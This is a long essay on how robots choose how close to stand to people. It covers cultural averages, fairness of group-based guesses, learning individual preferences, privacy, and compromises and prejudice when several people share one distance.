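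The Arabs stood 66 cm from the robots on average and the Germans 86 cm, with standard deviations of 20 and 26 cm. About 15% of the variation in distance is therefore between the groups, so knowing a person's group would reduce the typical error in guessing their distance by 8%. Even that reduction is uncertain because the samples are so small. A simple 95% confidence interval for the 20 cm difference runs from almost zero to about 40 cm.

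The researchers then tested the guess. Two robots walked up to each participant, stopping once at 65 cm (the Arab setting) and once at 85 cm (the German setting), then greeted them and talked gibberish. Most participants had also taken part in the first experiment. In both groups, half preferred the Arab setting and half the German one, so matching the distance to the person's culture brought no benefit.

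Half of the participants didn't notice that the distance had changed, and two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack them. Eresha and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who had noticed the change and had not been distracted. Five of the six Arabs in this subgroup preferred the Arab setting, as did two of the seven Germans. Four Germans preferred the German setting and one had no preference. So nine of the twelve people with a preference chose their own group's setting. If they had chosen at random, nine or more would have done so about 7% of the time. The researchers picked this subgroup after seeing the disappointing overall result, which weakens the evidence further.

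In both groups, participants who preferred the closer setting had scored lower on a questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots. The two groups had almost identical average scores. In this small sample, a designer would have learned more about people's preferences by asking how they felt about robots than by asking where they came from.

Joosse and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group*, surveyed 181 people online in China, the United States and Argentina about how close a robot should come when it approaches a group. Respondents generally wanted it to stay out of the intimate zone. Chinese respondents accepted closer approaches than American respondents did, and Argentinian respondents answered much like the Americans.

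These results are hard to reconcile with the 42-country survey, in which Argentinians let strangers come nearest and the Chinese were among those who kept them farthest away. The experiment with Arabs and Germans also conflicts with the survey. Saudi Arabia, the only Arab country surveyed, had the third-largest distance from strangers, much larger than Germany's. Based on the experiment, a designer would bring a robot closer to Arabs than to Germans, but based on the survey, they would keep it farther from Saudis than from Germans.

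The studies asked different questions, and "Arab" covers many countries, so each result may be right for the people and situation it concerns. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021), a later and much larger survey of 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, found differences even between countries with similar cultures. It concerned robots' roles, abilities and appearance, so it can't settle the disagreement about distance. For now, a designer can't be sure even whether to increase or decrease the distance.

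### When the guess goes wrong

The formula for the gain assumes that the designer knows which group each person belongs to. For migrants and people with more than one culture, there may be no single correct group. A student who was born in Vietnam, lives in Taipei and speaks English to a robot could belong to three groups, and a stateless person has no nationality. A robot that guesses someone's group from their face, name or accent will make further mistakes.

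Using the wrong group's average gives a worse guess than ignoring groups. In the example population, guessing the far group's 140 cm for members of the near group gives a root mean squared error of 67 cm, compared with 42 cm when the overall average is used for everyone. With two groups of equal size, guessing by group has a larger squared error than using the overall average once more than a quarter of people are in the wrong group. This limit doesn't depend on how far apart the groups are, because a larger difference increases the benefit of a right label and the added error from a wrong one by the same factor. A designer who knows how often the labels are wrong can avoid doing worse than the overall average by moving each guess towards it.

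Preferred distance can also differ within a country. Croatian islanders and mainlanders share a language, a religion and a health service, but *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports that islanders wanted more distance from strangers during the 2020 lockdown. The two groups wanted about the same distance from acquaintances and people close to them.

Using smaller groups as a remedy makes each average less reliable, because it comes from fewer people. If Romanian men vary as much as Croatians do, the average for the eight in the 2013 survey could easily be 20 cm too high or too low.

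The right distance also depends on the relationship. Romanians stand far from strangers but not from people they are close to, so a robot that added 40 cm to every distance for Romanian users would stand much too far from them at home once they knew it well. A household robot may start as something like a stranger and become familiar within weeks, so its designer would need to know which of a country's averages to use and when to switch.

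Finally, a national average may describe only the people researchers could easily reach. In the study by Sorokowska and colleagues, at least 31 of the 42 averages each come from a single site, and recruitment probably favoured city dwellers and people like the researchers' friends.

### Is it fair to guess from a group?

Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to their group's average because membership predicts something about them, not because of dislike for the group. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain how employers who could not observe a worker's productivity might judge applicants by race or sex. A robot that uses a person's background to choose how far away to stand does the same, because it can't observe the distance they prefer.

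A defender can point out that the robot must stand somewhere, and that the overall average is also a guess from a group, one made up of all users and dominated by the largest communities. When the group that prefers more distance is a small minority, a robot at the overall median stands too close for almost all of its members, whereas a robot at the group's own median stands too close for half of them. The guess is also meant to help the person being judged, whereas an employer who screens applicants by group does so for the employer's benefit. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues more broadly in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that nearly all decisions rely on generalisations, including many that we think of as individual judgements.

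The main objection is that people deserve to be treated as individuals. Someone who likes to talk up close, but whose group prefers more distance, gets a robot that stands far away because of what other people want. If differences between groups account for a fifth of the variation in preferred distance, which is realistic, about 40% of people would be better off if the robot ignored their group. A defender can reply that the other 60% gain more than these people lose, but this adds up benefits across people, which the objector rejects.

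Philosophers disagree about what treating someone as an individual requires. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has argued that it means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, which can include group membership. But if a robot can ask "Is this too close?" in two seconds, the person's answer is reasonably available too, and a designer who fixes the distance by nationality has ignored better evidence. Benjamin Eidelson puts more weight on respecting people's own choices. On his view, a robot that kept returning to a national average after someone had stepped closer would be disrespectful even if the average was accurate.

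Accuracy shouldn't be the only test for what a robot bases its guess on, because some good predictors are too private for it to use. PsyPost's *People with a history of child maltreatment prefer larger social distances* reports that, in a 43-country online study by Haim-Nachum and colleagues, people who reported more childhood maltreatment wanted more distance from both friends and strangers in every country. A country average can't reflect this difference between individuals, but hardly anyone would want a delivery robot to ask about childhood maltreatment or infer it from their records.

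The objection is weaker when the guess is brief and easy for the person to correct. If the robot starts 30 cm too far away and moves after one word, the person is uncomfortable for only a few seconds. After even a few clear answers from the person, there is little reason to keep using nationality. The case for using culture is much weaker when the guess becomes a rule. Gokmen and colleagues suggested that governments in countries with short preferred distances take "much more draconian and early preventive measures" against epidemics. A resident who already keeps 2 m from everyone would still face the stricter rules and could not correct the guess.

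Being able to correct a robot easily doesn't help someone who passes it once in a corridor, since the encounter ends before the robot learns anything. People who are unusual for their group would also have to correct every new device, while typical members would rarely need to. And a correction can't undo the impression the first distance gave. If a robot in a lobby stands farther from visitors who look foreign, they and everyone watching may reasonably think it is avoiding them, even if the figures it relies on are accurate.

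Basing the guess on the place instead of the person avoids much of this. A robot in Bucharest could start at a Romanian distance with everyone, without classifying anybody by face, name or passport. Suppose that 90% of the people in a building belong to the near group and 10% to the far group. Starting at their joint average of 86 cm gives a root mean squared error of 35 cm, compared with 42 cm when starting at the example population's overall average of 110 cm and 30 cm with a correct label for every person. This is more than half of the improvement that correct labels would give, and nobody in the lobby sees the robot start at a different distance with someone else. The minority still starts with a distance chosen mostly for others, so the robot should make it as easy as possible to ask for more room.

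## Learning each person's distance

Even the best starting guess will be wrong for most individuals. Per-user adaptation corrects it with evidence from the person the robot is dealing with. A small amount of this evidence helps a lot, because preferred distance varies much more between people than it does from trial to trial for one person.

### Asking, controls, stop signals and gaze

Asking is the simplest method, but each answer to "Is this too close?" shows only whether the person's ideal point is closer or farther than the current distance. Suppose a robot asks people in the example population this question at 110 cm, and each person's judgement varies by 15 cm from one occasion to the next. A single answer cuts the root mean squared miss from 42 to about 26 cm, whereas a correct group label cuts it only to 30 cm.

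Designers can collect many more answers by showing people recordings, but the answers depend on how people see the robot. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to choose between pairs of simulated robot paths near a person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in a virtual reality headset, on a screen from the person's viewpoint, and on a screen from above. Between any two views, 67 to 69% of answers agreed, compared with 50% expected by chance. Nobody judged a pair twice in the same view, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency. If each answer matched a stable preference 82% of the time, agreement would be about 70% even if the view made no difference.

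When the two views led to different choices, people tended to choose shorter, straighter paths on the screen, which sometimes took the robot closer to the person. When de Heuvel and colleagues trained a robot on everyone's headset answers, its closest approach to the person averaged 1.33 m. With the answers from above, it averaged 1.20 m, slightly closer than the 1.25 m of a robot trained without any preferences. It's therefore safer to ask people in the situation where they will meet the robot.

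A control lets the person set the distance directly, with a slider, a pair of buttons or the words "closer" and "back". In the stop-distance trials by Welsch and colleagues, participants could have the stranger move forward or back after the first stop. This adjustment corrects for slow reactions and for the bias of always approaching from far away. But a control works only for people who know about it and can use it. Someone who is carrying a child or doesn't speak the robot's language may put up with the default distance.

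A stop signal requires less of the person, who only has to react once. But the measured distance depends partly on the machinery. The distances that Gao and colleagues recorded, for example, include the effects of system delays, braking and camera error. A designer can correct for a known delay but not for a person's hesitation. People also react to more than distance. Of the 41 participants, 35 said the robot's speed affected when they stopped it, and 29 mentioned its sound.

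Whether the signal really stops the robot might also affect how close some people let it come. In *A personalized robot companion?* (Syrdal, Koay and colleagues, 2007), a robot approached 33 university staff and students in a living room. In one condition, pressing a button stopped the robot or made it turn away. In the other, the button only recorded the press and the robot kept coming. Average distances were about the same in both conditions. Extraverts let the robot come closer than introverts did when they could stop it, but this difference was much smaller when they couldn't. Personality did not predict people's distance overall. The study tested several traits in a small sample, so the finding about extraverts could be due to chance.

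Inferring comfort from bodily signals would spare people from answering questions about it. Kushina and colleagues tracked the eyes of the 19 people who talked with the humanoid robot Ameca. They trained eight kinds of program to tell comfortable conversations, rated at least 8 out of 10, from the rest, and tested each program on people whose data had not been used to train it. The best was a decision tree, which applies a series of thresholds. It relied most on the smallest pupil size during the conversation and was right 67% of the time. Its F1 score, which falls with both false alarms and missed cases, was 0.73.

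This result is weaker than it looks. The published precision and recall imply that 49 of the 76 conversations belonged to the more common class, so a program that always gave the more common answer would have been right 64% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.78. In an earlier experiment, where ten people talked with a human, a transformer (a type of neural network) scored 0.87 and a decision tree scored 0.54. With the robot, the transformer scored only 0.57. Each judgement also used about two and a half minutes of conversation, which is too slow for a robot passing someone in a corridor.

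Pupils also react to things that hardly affect where people want a robot to stop. Gao and colleagues found that participants' pupils were over 10% larger in the narrow room than in the wide one, although lighting was equal and stopping distances were similar. Stretching out the robot's arms changed stopping distances a lot but barely changed pupil size, and in the wide room pupils were slightly smaller with the arms out. A robot that used pupil size to choose its distance would therefore have adjusted for the room's width but not for its outstretched arms.

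### Weighing a reading against the starting guess

A single reading contains some error, so a robot shouldn't simply replace its starting guess with it. The standard rule weights the two by their variances. Let m be the starting guess and V the variance of people's ideal points around it. Let y be the reading and E the variance of its error. Then:

new estimate = m + w(y − m), where w = V/(V + E)

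remaining variance = VE/(V + E)

The weight w is close to 1 when people vary widely and the reading is precise, and close to 0 when people are similar or the reading is imprecise.

Welsch and colleagues found trial-to-trial variation of up to 15 cm. Using 15 cm as the error, E is 15² = 225. Suppose a member of the far group stops the robot at 100 cm. If the robot starts from that group's average, m is 140 and V is 900, so w is 900/1,125 = 0.8. The new estimate is 140 + 0.8 × (100 − 140) = 108 cm. If the robot starts from the whole population's average, m is 110 and V is 1,800, so w is 0.89 and the estimate is 101 cm.

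The table shows the typical error that remains in each case, and the error if the robot ignores its starting guess and averages the readings:

| Stop trials | Starting from the group average | Starting from the population average | Readings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 cm | 42.4 cm | – |
| 1 | 13.4 cm | 14.1 cm | 15.0 cm |
| 2 | 10.0 cm | 10.3 cm | 10.6 cm |
| 4 | 7.3 cm | 7.4 cm | 7.5 cm |

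Knowing a person's group reduces the error by 12 cm before the first trial, but by only 0.7 cm after it. One trial puts about 71% of people within 15 cm of their ideal point, compared with 38% for a correct group label and 24% for the overall average.

The label still helps somewhat when the signal is imprecise. If a robot infers distance from body movements with an error of 40 cm, its error after one reading is 24 cm with the label and 29 cm without it. A wrong label still reduces accuracy after one stop trial. If the robot mistakes members of the near group for members of the far group, its error after that trial is 18 cm, compared with 14.1 cm without any label.

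The robot should still leave a margin. If crowding is 2.9 times as bad as excess distance, it should add about 9 cm to its estimate after one trial. The best single distance for the whole population was 31 cm beyond the average, so one trial with a person removes most of the extra distance needed.

All this assumes that readings are as likely to be too long as too short, because more trials don't remove a bias. If people stop the robot only when they can't stand it any closer, four trials give a precise estimate of the closest distance they tolerate, which is shorter than the distance they prefer.

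### Robots that adjust their own distance

In 2008 the roboticist Noriaki Mitsunaga and his colleagues described a robot that adapted to people without asking them what they preferred. It read a person's small body signals and adjusted its distance, its eye contact, and the speed and timing of its movements. The learning method, policy gradient reinforcement learning, tries slight variations on the current settings and shifts the settings toward the variations that get better reactions. In a pilot study with twelve people, the robot adapted to individual preferences. It needs to try many variations because it adjusts several settings at once, and a person who relaxes after it has moved back and looked away may be reacting to either change.

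Most learned navigation programs fix in advance how much to favour a short route over keeping well clear of obstacles. *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference* (2020) describes a program that can adjust to a person's preference after training. A user who values room over speed could then have the robot take a longer route.

More recent work uses data from many people to learn about a new user quickly. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, start with a crowd's choices between pairs of robot behaviours. A neural network turns each behaviour into a list of numbers, and the program subtracts the numbers for the rejected behaviour from those for the chosen one. Principal component analysis then finds the few main directions along which people's choices differ. A new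 user compares some pairs of behaviours, and the program uses the answers to learn how much weight this person gives to each direction. It then trains a robot controller to suit those weights.

Comfortable distance could fit this scheme. Under the squared rule, a person with ideal point x scores distance d as −(d − x)², which equals −d² + 2xd − x². The last term is the same at every distance, so it doesn't affect the person's choices. People therefore differ only in the weight they give to d, and the robot could learn the rest from the crowd.

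Kalra and colleagues tested their method on simulated driving, reaching, walking and kitchen tasks. For new users whose goals were missing from the training data, 30 answers were enough to predict 81% of further choices in driving and 100% in reaching, compared with 43% and 42% for an earlier method. The higher figures come from the version that used labels showing which answers came from the same person. But each user was simulated and cared about a single objective, such as speed, and none of the tasks involved keeping a distance from someone. The results therefore don't show whether the method could distinguish a person who wants 100 cm from one who wants 130 cm.

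Neither of the latest systems adapts its distance to a real person yet. Kalra and colleagues worked in simulation, and Kushina and colleagues estimated comfort while the robot stayed in place.

### First encounters and the cost of exploring

A robot has no readings for someone it is meeting for the first time, so it has to guess a starting distance. If it starts at the example population's average of 110 cm, it crowds half the people before it learns anything. It could instead start at 2 m, where it would crowd only about 1% of the population, and move closer until the person stops it.

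This takes time, and the robot can still overshoot. A robot that starts 3.5 m from a person whose ideal distance is 1 m has 2.5 m to cover. At 0.4 m per second, the approach takes about six seconds, and a half-second delay in stopping leaves the robot 20 cm too close. At 0.1 m per second, it overshoots by only 5 cm, but the approach takes 25 seconds. Slowing from 0.4 to 0.1 m per second when the robot is 2 m away is a reasonable compromise and takes about 14 seconds in total. On the scale used by Welsch and colleagues, the slower finish reduces the discomfort caused by overshooting from 27 points to 7.

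A robot that waits too far away also causes discomfort. For someone who wants to talk at 1 m, a robot at 2 m causes 46 points of discomfort, although this falls as it approaches. A robot that only needs to pass someone shouldn't try to learn their preferred distance, since asking them to choose one would take longer than the encounter.

Some learning methods require the robot to come too close. If it moves 10 cm closer on each visit until the person objects, it has to cross the person's limit to find it. In the living-room trials, when the button only recorded people's preferences, the robot kept approaching until it was 12 cm away. The researchers needed this condition to study control, but a commercial robot doesn't need it. It can ask people to stop it where the distance feels right, which measures their ideal distance without testing how close they will tolerate. However, the robot then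 never learns how much closer it could come in an emergency or a narrow doorway.

Exploring takes more feedback when a robot has to learn more than one distance. In *Human-in-the-Loop Robot Planning with Non-Contextual Bandit Feedback*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used people's complaints or satisfaction ratings to plan a robot's whole path. A path has so many points to adjust that searching over them directly may take too many ratings to be practical, so they used a neural network to compress each path into a few numbers and searched among those.

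The search can also use fewer trials. *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) describes Bayesian optimisation as popular for tuning systems to people because it needs fewer user evaluations than other methods. A program estimates how satisfied the person would be with each setting and how uncertain that estimate is, then uses both to choose the next setting to try. The method named in the paper's title learns its starting assumptions from models of users. This saves trials for people the models describe well, but it may misdirect the search for unusual users, as a wrong group label does.

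### When silence looks like consent

A robot that learns people's preferred distance only from their complaints will treat everyone who doesn't complain as comfortable. In *SRL Proxemics*, Zhou, Takashita and colleagues (2026) fitted 18 people with a pair of robotic arms worn on the back. A hidden operator controlled the arms while the wearer did handover and assembly tasks. Nobody pressed the stop button, although several participants found the arms' approaches "too close".

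Gao and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, people may step back, turn sideways, speak to the robot or show no reaction. They may stay quiet because they are being polite, are unsure what the button does, or want to finish the task.

Suppose a robot stops 110 cm from someone in the example population, and the person says nothing. If everyone who felt crowded spoke up, silence would mean that the person's ideal distance is below 110 cm. The best estimate would fall to 75 cm, which would justify moving 35 cm closer. If only one in five crowded people spoke up, there would still be a 44% chance that the silent person is crowded. The best estimate would then be 106 cm, which would justify moving only 4 cm closer.

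The safest remedy is for the robot to treat silence as no evidence and move closer only when the person asks or agrees. It will then stay too far from people who would like it closer but never say so. Asking them occasionally would help, but each question interrupts what they are doing. Some people who wore robotic arms in *SRL Proxemics* wanted the arms to retreat when body signals showed arousal. That would protect people who don't speak up, but a person's pulse also rises when they are excited or busy, and the robot would retreat then too.

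### Profiles in a new context

A distance that a robot learns in one task may not suit another. Koay, Syrdal and colleagues (2007), in *Living with Robots*, analysed the same living-room trials and found that the task clearly affected how close people wanted the robot. They wanted it about 60 cm away when it only approached and turned round, and 61 cm away when they gave it spoken commands, but let it come to 49 cm when they had to look under cups on its tray. A distance learned during the cup task would therefore be 12 cm too short for spoken commands.

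The robot's manner can matter far more. In *Come Closer*, Moujahid, Robb and colleagues (2023) recorded how close 120 visitors came to a stationary robot receptionist over six weeks. The robot spoke to half of them in a lower, slower, quieter voice with reserved wording, and to the rest in a higher, faster, louder voice with chattier wording. Visitors' closest approach averaged 0.99 m with the reserved version and 1.36 m with the chatty one.

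These averages include people who just walked past, at about 1.8 m in both conditions. Among visitors who talked to the robot, the averages were 0.61 m and 1.19 m. Moujahid and colleagues attribute the difference to the robot's apparent personality, but loudness could explain much of it. They kept the volume between 58 and 64 decibels, and doubling the distance would roughly cancel out a 6-decibel difference, so visitors may have stood where they could hear the robot comfortably. Either way, a software update that changed the robot's voice could make its stored distances wrong by more than half a metre.

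A single distance may not be enough even for one task. The people who wore robotic arms wanted tight control over movements near the head and torso but allowed more freedom farther out, so Zhou and colleagues propose separate rules for different zones of the body and parts of the arm.

A robot could store a separate distance for each situation, but it would have fewer readings for each and would have to start again in every new one. It could instead store how much more or less room a person wants than the average user, and add that difference to the average for the current situation. Someone who wants 20 cm more than average in conversation would also get 20 cm more than average during the cup task. This works only if a person's difference from the average is about the same in every situation, which may not be true. In a new situation, the robot can allow for this uncertainty by increasing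 V, so that the next reading counts for more.

### Drift

Preferences also change over time. With the 54% rise during the pandemic, a person who had taught a robot to stay 100 cm away would have come to prefer 154 cm. A robot still using the stored distance would have come too close, and the person, having taught it the right distance, would have had no reason to expect that.

A precise profile is slow to correct when the person's preference changes. After four trials, the remaining error in the example is about 7 cm, so the formula gives the old estimate much more weight than a new reading. If the person now stops the robot at 154 cm, the estimate rises only from 100 to about 111 cm. The estimate would need eleven such readings to come within 15 cm of the new preference.

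The usual remedy is to let V grow while the profile is not in use. If the designer adds 900 to V to allow for two years of possible change, the same reading raises the estimate to 144 cm. But for people whose preferences haven't changed, one unusual reading now moves the setting too far, and their typical error after it would be about 12 cm instead of 7 cm. A robot could avoid some of this error by checking with returning users before it comes as close as it used to, though this means asking them one more question.

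### Habituation

Exposure to a robot can change the distance a person prefers. Koay and colleagues followed 12 of the living-room participants for five weeks, with eight sessions of about an hour each. Their average distance was 56.5 cm in the first week, 57 cm in the second and 51.4 cm in the fifth. In this small sample, the drop of about 5 cm fell just short of statistical significance (p = .066). If the drop is real, a check after one week would have wrongly suggested that preferences were stable.

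At first, people let mechanical-looking robots come closer than humanoid ones, but by the second week this difference was also no longer reliable. A designer who set a permanent distance based on first impressions would preserve a reaction that might have worn off.

Koay and colleagues conclude that people who are used to a robot prefer to be more in control. In the fifth week, when the button could not stop the robot, seven of the twelve participants named the spoken commands as the most comfortable task and one named the cup task. When the button worked, four chose the commands and five the cup task. People who are happy to have the robot closer may therefore object if it comes closer by itself.

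Habituation also makes it hard to judge whether a robot has learned well. Suppose the robot moves 5 cm closer after every visit without a complaint. If people's discomfort wears off as it does so, its estimate seems to become more accurate, but the robot has partly trained its users to accept its mistakes. The record of complaints looks the same if people are still uncomfortable but stop complaining. The robot would keep moving closer until it reached the limit of their tolerance.

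To guard against this, a robot can offer to move back as often as it offers to come closer, and keep its distance fixed between offers. Researchers can also give some users a constant distance for several weeks and compare their preferences with those of users whose robot adapts. Both remedies slow adaptation, and users in the constant group have a worse setting during those weeks.

### Privacy

Recording a person's comfortable distance carries a privacy risk because it is weakly related to more sensitive facts, including autism and childhood maltreatment. Groups overlap far too much to diagnose anyone from their comfortable distance alone, but the risk grows when a company combines this distance with other records, or stores how it changes with each person someone meets.

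Measuring someone's preferred distance usually reveals more than the distance. A stop button records just one number and a time, but eye tracking continuously records where someone looks and how their pupils react. Moujahid and colleagues collected only positions, durations and the robot's transcripts of what visitors said, without audio, video or demographic information. But the robot was part of the building's visitor system, so an operator who combined the robot's records with the visitor records could find out how close each named visitor had stood and what they had said.

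Removing identities hurts systems that learn from a crowd. Kalra and colleagues compared training with and without knowledge of which answers came from the same person. In a kitchen simulation, the success rate without this knowledge fell from 83% to 33% with two possible tasks and from 66% to 5% with four. The program's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell much less, from 100% to 90% with two tasks and from 78% to 72% with four, so a designer who checked only the predictions would have missed most of the damage.

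The method only has to group answers by person, so a random code could replace each name. The operator could delete the codes after training. Codes protect people less than complete anonymity would, because a long series of answers can be distinctive enough to identify someone.

A robot that needs to learn only a single distance loses very little by deleting everything when a visitor leaves, because one stop trial on the next visit reduces its typical error from 42 cm to 14 cm again. Repeating the trial would be tiresome for someone who meets dozens of robots a day. They could keep the number on their own phone and send it to each robot, although any robot that receives it could also keep a copy.

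## When two people share one distance, and which wishes should count

Even when a robot has learned exactly how far away each user wants it to be, those preferences don't determine which distance to use when one has to serve two users. Suppose Maya is most comfortable at 80 cm and Tom at 140 cm. If they meet as avatars in a virtual world, there is only one distance between them, and learning more about either person won't show what it should be.

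### Splitting the difference, taking turns and bargaining

The table uses Welsch and colleagues' slopes (1.35 points of discomfort per centimetre too close, 0.46 per centimetre too far) and assumes that a point is equally bad for both people.

| Rule | Distance | Maya's discomfort | Tom's discomfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller distance | 80 cm | 0 | 81 | 81 |
| Midpoint | 110 cm | 14 | 40 | 54 |
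| Equal discomfort | 125 cm | 21 | 20 | 41 |
| Larger distance | 140 cm | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Taking turns (average) | 80 or 140 cm | 14 | 40 | 54 |

At the midpoint, Tom's discomfort is about three times Maya's, even though each is 30 cm from their ideal distance. The larger of their two ideal distances gives the lowest total discomfort, but Maya bears all of it. If discomfort rises linearly with the gap from the ideal, the same is true for any two people, as long as being too close is even slightly worse than being too far apart. If discomfort rises with the square of the gap instead, the lowest total for Maya and Tom is at 125 cm.

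Taking turns gives each of them the same average discomfort as the midpoint, but Tom's discomfort is 81 points half the time and zero the rest. Under the squared rule, taking turns is twice as bad as the midpoint. It makes more sense for a household robot that Maya and Tom use at different times, but then they don't have to share a distance at all.

Maya and Tom could also bargain. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two people should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose the conversation ends if they can't agree, and Maya would rather leave than talk at more than 170 cm, while Tom would rather leave than talk at less than 100 cm. If their discomfort changes linearly with distance, Nash's solution is halfway between those limits, at 135 cm. If Tom needs Maya's help and would put up with 60 cm, it drops to 115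 cm. Bargaining therefore puts more of the discomfort on whoever has more to lose by leaving, which makes it a poor way to divide discomfort between a patient and a doctor.

Some rules also reward exaggeration. Under the midpoint rule, Tom can get his 140 cm by claiming to want 200 cm, and Maya can bring the distance back to 110 cm by claiming to want 20 cm. Under the larger-distance rule, neither gains by lying. The same is true if the designer adds a fixed third number, like Moulin's phantom voter, and takes the median of the three. If that number is 110 cm, Maya and Tom still get the midpoint, but the designer has to justify the number.

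Meta, which runs the virtual world Horizon Worlds, chose a version of the larger-distance rule. *Introducing a Personal Boundary for Horizon Worlds and Venues* (Sharma, 2022) describes an invisible barrier that stopped avatars almost 4 feet (about 1.2 m) apart by default. Meta soon let users keep the barrier for everyone or only for people they don't know, or switch it off. When two users with different settings meet, the more restrictive setting applies. The system halts the avatar that is moving forward, so the person who wants to come closer has to give way.

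At first, the barrier forced users to stretch out their arms to high-five each other, and in 2023 Meta adjusted it to make such gestures easier. Users can also only switch the barrier on or off, not set its distance, so Tom could not ask for 140 cm. According to Meta's *Understand the personal boundary setting in worlds*, the barrier is compulsory for children.

### A robot approaching a group

Adding up discomfort protects Tom less as more people like Maya join the group. If he stands with three of them, each extra centimetre between 80 and 140 cm reduces his discomfort by 1.35 points and adds 1.38 points to the others' combined discomfort, so the total barely changes with distance. With four, the total is lowest at 80 cm, where all 81 points of it are Tom's.

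The larger-distance rule has the opposite weakness. The person who wants the most room sets the distance for everybody, and a bigger group is more likely to include someone who wants a lot. In the example population, the largest ideal point is typically about 136 cm in a pair, 160 cm in a group of five and 173 cm in a group of ten.

A robot facing a group can stand at a different distance from each person, while two people talking to each other must share one distance. The robot can stand 80 cm from Maya and 140 cm from Tom if they are between 60 and 220 cm apart. If they are 1 m apart, the right spot is almost directly in front of Maya, slightly to the side away from Tom. If they are a couple standing 40 cm apart, no such spot exists. With three or more people, there is usually no spot at the right distance from everyone, because the robot can adjust only two coordinates.

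A robot that stands in front of Maya may also seem to be talking only to her. A robot museum guide could turn its head towards Tom and speak a little louder, but at some point he may prefer being slightly crowded to being left out.

### Should the person who wants more room prevail?

The larger-distance rule also has a moral defence that doesn't involve adding up discomfort. Standing closer than Tom wants intrudes on him, while keeping Maya farther away than she would like only denies her an opportunity. On this view, closeness, like talking or touching, needs the agreement of both people, and either can refuse without giving a reason.

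The defence applies only to people who want more room when someone else approaches them. If Maya is sitting on a bench when Tom arrives, his wish for 140 cm is a reason for him to sit elsewhere, not for her to move. The room a person can claim also needs an upper limit, or one person who wants 4 m could empty a waiting room. When only one person and a robot are involved, the case for the person is much simpler because the robot has no comfort to weigh against theirs.

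Speech is about 5 decibels quieter at 140 cm than at 80 cm, which may be enough to leave a person with hearing loss unable to follow a conversation in a noisy room. People who sign may instead want more room than people who speak, because they need to see each other's hands and faces. Someone's need for a certain distance in order to take part should normally outweigh another person's mild unease. A microphone or live captions could sometimes meet the need without bringing anyone closer.

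A carer cannot wash or dress a patient from 140 cm away. If the carer wants more room, the job is a good reason to give way, though not to put up with harassment. If the patient wants more room, closeness is an intrusion even when it is necessary, so the carer should ask first and step back afterwards. A robot that lifts patients should do the same. Giving priority to whoever wants more room is therefore a sensible default that urgent needs and accepted duties can override.

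Keeping away from someone can also be an insult, particularly where people expect friends or guests to stand close. When people keep away from someone because of that person's race or religion, it's hard to call the distance just a lost opportunity.

### Distances that reflect prejudice

*The nonverbal mediation of self-fulfilling prophecies in interracial interaction* (Word, Zanna and Cooper, 1974) reports the classic experiments on this. White interviewers who did not know the study's purpose sat farther from Black job applicants than from white ones, gave them shorter interviews and made more speech errors. The researchers then trained interviewers to treat white applicants in either the closer or the more distant way. Judges rated the performance of applicants who got the distant treatment as worse. Those applicants also sat farther away in return and rated their interviewers as less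 adequate and less friendly.

This reaction can mislead a system that learns from behaviour. A program that recorded where those applicants sat would have stored a long distance as their own preference, although it was partly a response to how the interviewer had treated them.

More recently, Bryce Dietrich and Melissa Sands used New York traffic cameras to measure how far 3,552 pedestrians kept from pairs of people working with the researchers. Pedestrians passed about 4 inches (10 cm) farther from Black pairs than from white ones. Frese (2025), in *Report for the Nature Human Behaviour Mass Reproduction Initiative*, reproduced the result from the original data and found that it held in many, but not all, alternative analyses.

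Legewie, Shiffer-Sebba and colleagues (2025), in *A comment on "Seeing racial avoidance on New York City streets"*, ran a similar experiment in Berlin. Pedestrians kept about 15 cm farther from Muslim men in jalabiyas, a religious garment, than from white men in jeans and T-shirts. The pattern reversed on some streets, and the overall difference was statistically significant under one method of calculating the error but not under another. Because the two groups also dressed differently, the experiment can't separate a reaction to ethnicity from a reaction to religious dress.

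Virtual reality lets researchers change an avatar's appearance while keeping everything else roughly constant. In *Surrogate bias*, Lisi, Giometti and colleagues (2026) asked 48 white heterosexual men to approach avatars and stop at a comfortable distance. Men who scored high on a questionnaire about disgust towards other social groups kept African female avatars about 9 cm farther away than white female ones. There was no such effect for male avatars.

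But extra distance does not always come from hostility. In *The space between us*, Goff, Steele and Davies (2008) told white participants to expect a conversation with a Black partner. Participants kept farther away when the situation made them worry about appearing racist, and neither open nor implicit prejudice predicted their distance. So a designer can't tell from extra distance alone that someone is prejudiced, and the person kept away may not be able to tell either.

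### Should a system learn such a wish?

If a user stands 10 cm farther from one group of avatars than from another, and the trial-to-trial error is 15 cm, a program would need about 18 readings per group before the difference exceeded twice its standard error. A virtual world could easily collect that many. If the program can see each avatar's skin colour, it may learn a pattern based on colour without anyone intending it, and then start keeping some avatars farther from the user.

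The designer can prevent this by leaving skin colour out of the information the program uses. A user who prefers to keep 110 cm from white avatars and 120 cm from Black ones, and who meets equally many of each, would then get 115 cm with everybody. That is 5 cm from what the user wants in each case, a third of the 15 cm error in a single reading. If the program did use skin colour, the people kept farther away would face a larger burden, because they would meet the same treatment from one user after another.

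Adding up discomfort would give the opposite answer. Being 10 cm too close causes the prejudiced user 13.5 points of discomfort, while being 10 cm too far away causes the other person only 4.6. The total would favour honouring the wish, unless the designer also counted the insult. If nine users shared the wish, the total in its favour would be nine times as large. This is a version of an old objection to utilitarianism, that it can justify harming a small minority if a large enough majority dislikes them.

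### Harsanyi, Dworkin and Goodin on which wishes to leave out

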